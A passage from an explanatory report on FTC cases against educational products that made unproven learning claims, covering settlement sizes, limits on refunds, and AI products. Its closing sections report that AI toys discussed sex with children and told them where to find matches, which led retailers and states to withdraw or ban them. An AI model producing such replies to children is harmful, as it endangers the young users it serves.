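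In its complaint, the FTC quoted a LearningRx brochure that promised an average gain of 15 IQ points in 12 weeks. IQ tests usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the claimed gain is 1.0 standard deviations, more than three times the average effect of human tutoring. If LearningRx got the figure by testing the same people before and after, some of the gain may have come from practice at taking the test. The company also cited an estimate that 10 IQ points were worth $9,000 to $18,000 a year and invited readers to multiply that by 40 years, which gives $360,000 to $720,000. Like conversions to months of learning, this result depended on an assumption that nobody had tested on the company's own customers.

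LearningRx disputed that its evidence was poor. After settling, the company published a detailed defense of its claims, according to *It's Not Just In Your Head*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye.

### What the settlements cost

News reports of these cases often lead with the size of the judgment, but the sellers had to pay much less:

| Settlement | Judgment | Required payment |
|---|---|---|
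| Hooked on Phonics (1995) | None | None |
| Your Baby Can Read, company and former chief executive (2012) | $185 million | $500,000 |
| Your Baby Can Read, creator and his company (2014) | Over $185 million | $300,000 |
| WordSmart (2014) | $18.7 million | $147,400 |
| Jungle Rangers (2015) | None announced | None announced |
| Lumosity (2016) | $50 million | $2 million |
| LearningRx (2016) | $4 million | $200,000 |

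The orders suspended the rest of each judgment, in several cases because of the seller's finances. The required payments total about $3.1 million, nearly two thirds of it from Lumosity. The sellers of Your Baby Can Read took in more than $185 million, equal to roughly 925,000 kits at $200 each, and had to pay $800,000, or less than a dollar a kit.

When the FTC settled with Focus Education, each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000. But an order binds only the companies and people it names, so the FTC would have to bring a new case against a rival that made the same claim. Other companies may change their ads after reading about a settlement, as the FTC clearly hopes, but they don't owe a penalty for ignoring it.

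Nearly all of these sellers promised a specific result or said that science had proved their claims, and some did both. Softer phrases such as "supports learning" are probably less likely to lead to a case. The six sellers also advertised heavily, often on television, which may be partly why the FTC noticed them. If the FTC has never contacted a company, that doesn't mean the company's evidence is good enough.

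### Complaints that ended with edited ads

Many complaints never lead to an order. In 2006 the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, now called Fairplay, complained to the FTC that Baby Einstein and Brainy Baby were deceptively marketing videos for children under two as educational. The FTC closed both investigations on December 5, 2007, according to its *Staff Closing Letters* page.

Chief Marketer's *Disney Unveils New Baby Einstein Site After Complaints* reports that both companies had agreed to make substantial changes to their websites and to have evidence for future claims. Disney's Baby Einstein had removed many testimonials and rewritten some product descriptions. The campaigners welcomed the changes but said the FTC was telling companies that "it's okay to lie to parents" as long as they promised to stop. They also noted that the site still carried the claim that one video "fosters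 the development of your toddler's speech and language skills."

Two years later, parents got some money without an FTC order when Disney offered $15.99 per DVD for up to four Baby Einstein DVDs per household, or about $64 in total. According to the University of Washington (2009), the campaigners had threatened a class-action lawsuit. The refund per product was far more than the Your Baby Can Read settlements could have paid.

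The FTC often closes a case once a company withdraws its claims. Baby Bee Bright sold an audio system for playing sounds to babies before birth and claimed that it helped their cognitive development. In a letter to the company's lawyer, FTC official Heather Hippsley (2009) said the agency was closing its investigation because the company had removed the claims from its website and packaging and had promised to have evidence for any future ones. She added that closing the case did not mean the company had obeyed the law, though advertisers sometimes present a closed investigation as evidence that they did nothing wrong.

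Public pressure can work faster than an investigation. On August 7, 2013, the same campaigners filed complaints about baby apps from Fisher-Price and a smaller company, Open Solutions. Within five days, Open Solutions removed its claims that the apps taught language, math, logic and reading, according to the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (2013), which then withdrew its complaint against the company.

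Fisher-Price did not withdraw its claims. In a radio report by Sydell (2013), the company replied that a great deal of research had gone into its apps and that the campaigners' accusations were unsupported. This did not fully answer the complaint, because research can go into an app's design without anyone testing whether babies learn from it. The FTC does not appear to have announced any action against Fisher-Price.

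### The advertising industry's own reviews

The Children's Advertising Review Unit, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, reviews advertising aimed at children under 13. A complaint about a cartoon commercial in which a toy robot promises to make children smarter would naturally go there. Most ads for tutors are aimed at parents, so complaints about them would more likely go to the National Advertising Division, which criticized Hooked on Phonics.

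These reviews are voluntary, and neither body can fine a company or order refunds. Their main leverage is that they can refer a case to the government. For example, the FTC's list of closing letters includes a 2007 letter to Paws, Incorporated about websites that the children's unit had referred.

The Hooked on Phonics case suggests both a strength and a weakness of industry review. The industry reviewers found the main problems three years before the FTC announced its settlement, probably with much less time and money. But Gateway's promise to address their concerns did not resolve the matter, and it took a government order to legally require the company to have evidence for its claims.

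### Refunds after 2021

Until 2021, the FTC regularly used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask federal courts to make sellers refund customers. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) says the agency obtained the overwhelming majority of its refunds in fraud cases this way for forty years. The Supreme Court then ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about payday loans, that Section 13(b) does not authorize the agency to obtain money for consumers. The FTC can still use it to stop a deceptive ad. In its April 2026 testimony, the agency told Congress that new legislation could restore the power to seek refunds.

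The FTC can still seek refunds, though more slowly, by first obtaining an order through its own administrative process and then asking a court. It must show that a reasonable person would have known the seller's conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This would be easier to prove against a company that invented its results than against one that sincerely misread a weak study, although parents might lose the same amount of money to either.

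The FTC can still seek money when a company also breaks certain rules, such as those on telemarketing. WordSmart, for example, allegedly called people on the Do Not Call list. Companies can also agree to pay as part of a settlement. In 2025 the FTC returned over $15.5 million to customers of Career Step, an online training company for adults that had exaggerated graduates' job prospects.

These differences help explain why the largest payments by education companies may have nothing to do with learning. ABCmouse, an online learning program for young children, agreed in 2020 to pay $10 million, about three times the combined payments in the six learning cases. The FTC's complaint was about subscriptions and did not accuse the program of failing to teach. According to Citizen Newspaper Group, the order requires ABCmouse to explain its charges clearly, get customers' consent before billing them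 automatically and make it simple to cancel.

A second FTC case involving Hooked on Phonics was about privacy. Its later seller, Gateway Learning, had rented out customers' information. According to ClickZ's *"Hooked on Phonics" Firm Settles FTC Privacy Charges*, the company gave up the $4,600 it had earned from doing so. Parents who read that the FTC has acted against a learning app may therefore want to check whether the case was about its teaching, its billing or its handling of data.

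### AI products

The closest AI precedent is a 2025 FTC case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53 percent on general text. It also alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing but sold the detector for much broader use. The order bars the company from claiming a particular accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

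A company that advertises a children's tutor by citing a trial with undergraduates would be open to a similar objection. But learning claims are harder to check than claims about detectors, because testing a tutor takes a trial with pupils, while anyone can run a detector on a few hundred texts of known origin and count its mistakes. The FTC would therefore be more likely to rely on the company's lack of evidence, as it did with Your Baby Can Read.

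In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into AI chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor these products and limit harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry was mainly about safety, not whether children learn. It is a study and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, though it could lead to cases later.

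In a March 12, 2026 letter, US senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand told the FTC's chairman that toy companies advertise "academic tutoring" and better problem-solving without evidence (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked the agency to investigate the companies, to seek a court order quickly stopping the marketing where it was deceptive, and to check whether the toys complied with children's privacy law.

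The senators' letter makes a sound legal argument and is more careful than some of the campaigning against AI toys. The senators accept that a language model might help a child learn when its use is carefully planned, but they object to companies advertising that benefit before anyone has measured it. The FTC does not appear to have announced a case in response.

### AI toys withdrawn over safety

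Stores and state governments acted faster than the FTC, for different reasons. In November 2026, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that some AI toys discussed sex or told children where to find matches. Later that month, on November 23, Fairplay and more than 150 other groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's AI toys.

In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, Giella (2026) reports that Amazon then removed toys from brands including Miko and Curio. Amazon said sellers of AI toys need its approval in advance and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. It did not mention requiring sellers to show that a toy teaches what is promised on its packaging. Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few toys and that AI companions marketed to adults were still on sale.

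Walmart and Macy's have also stopped selling new AI toys for children, according to *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026). *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that eBay had not followed Amazon as of December 2.

New York went further when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on November 24 on toys with AI chatbots marketed to children aged 12 and under. The ban lasts through 2031 and covers making, distributing and selling the toys, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It takes effect after 90 days, in late February 2027, so it will not cover the 2026 holiday season (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). Hochul justified the ban by citing toys that were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and engaging in explicit talk.

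California has passed a similar pause, which will soon ban sales of AI chatbot toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Belsky (2026) reports in *When a toy becomes a friend* that the law covers sales to children under 16.

None of these decisions depended on a finding that the toys fail to teach. A toy that tells a child where to find matches might still teach new words, so the withdrawals don't prove that the learning claims were false. If a company fixed its safety problems and got its toy back on sale, that wouldn't support its learning claims either, because a safe toy might teach nothing.

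The bans could also make the learning question harder to answer. Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued against the California bill while the legislature was considering it. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026), he predicts that researchers will know about as little in 2031 as they do now. He would prefer more outside testing, citing Kumma, a talking teddy bear that its maker withdrew and audited after PIRG published the bear's dangerous replies.

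His prediction seems too pessimistic, because researchers in other states and countries can still study the toys, as the Cambridge team did in London. But he is probably right that the bans will slow research in two large states, especially if companies stop developing toys for the US market. The case for the bans is that children should not be the ones to discover a toy's faults while researchers are still studying it. Its strength depends mainly on how dangerous the toys are in ordinary play, which tests by adults asking about knives and sex can't show.

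### Do proof rules favor large companies?

Small companies can reasonably object to demands for strict proof. A simple trial needs nearly 800 pupils to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Google can easily pay for that, but a company with five employees may not be able to. The tutor may also have changed by the time the results arrive. An unknown company may need a striking claim to get noticed, while a well-known one can sell an untested tutor on its reputation without saying anything specific about learning.

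This is a good argument for matching the evidence to the claim, which the law already aims to do by taking the cost of the evidence into account, but a weaker one for letting small companies promise gains they haven't measured. A small company can still describe what its tutor does, or report a pilot study and state its limits, while it collects evidence. The six sellers that settled had promised results such as reading Harry Potter at age three and gaining 15 IQ points. Their cases are little evidence that the FTC punishes modest claims based on small trials.

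Lax enforcement can also hurt small companies. Suppose two small companies sell reading apps and each has $200,000 to spend. One pays for a randomized trial, finds an effect of 0.1 and advertises that result. The other buys ads promising a year of extra progress. Most parents can't tell which claim has a trial behind it, so the second company will probably sell more. It may risk little more than having to change its ads, because the FTC now has a harder time obtaining refunds.
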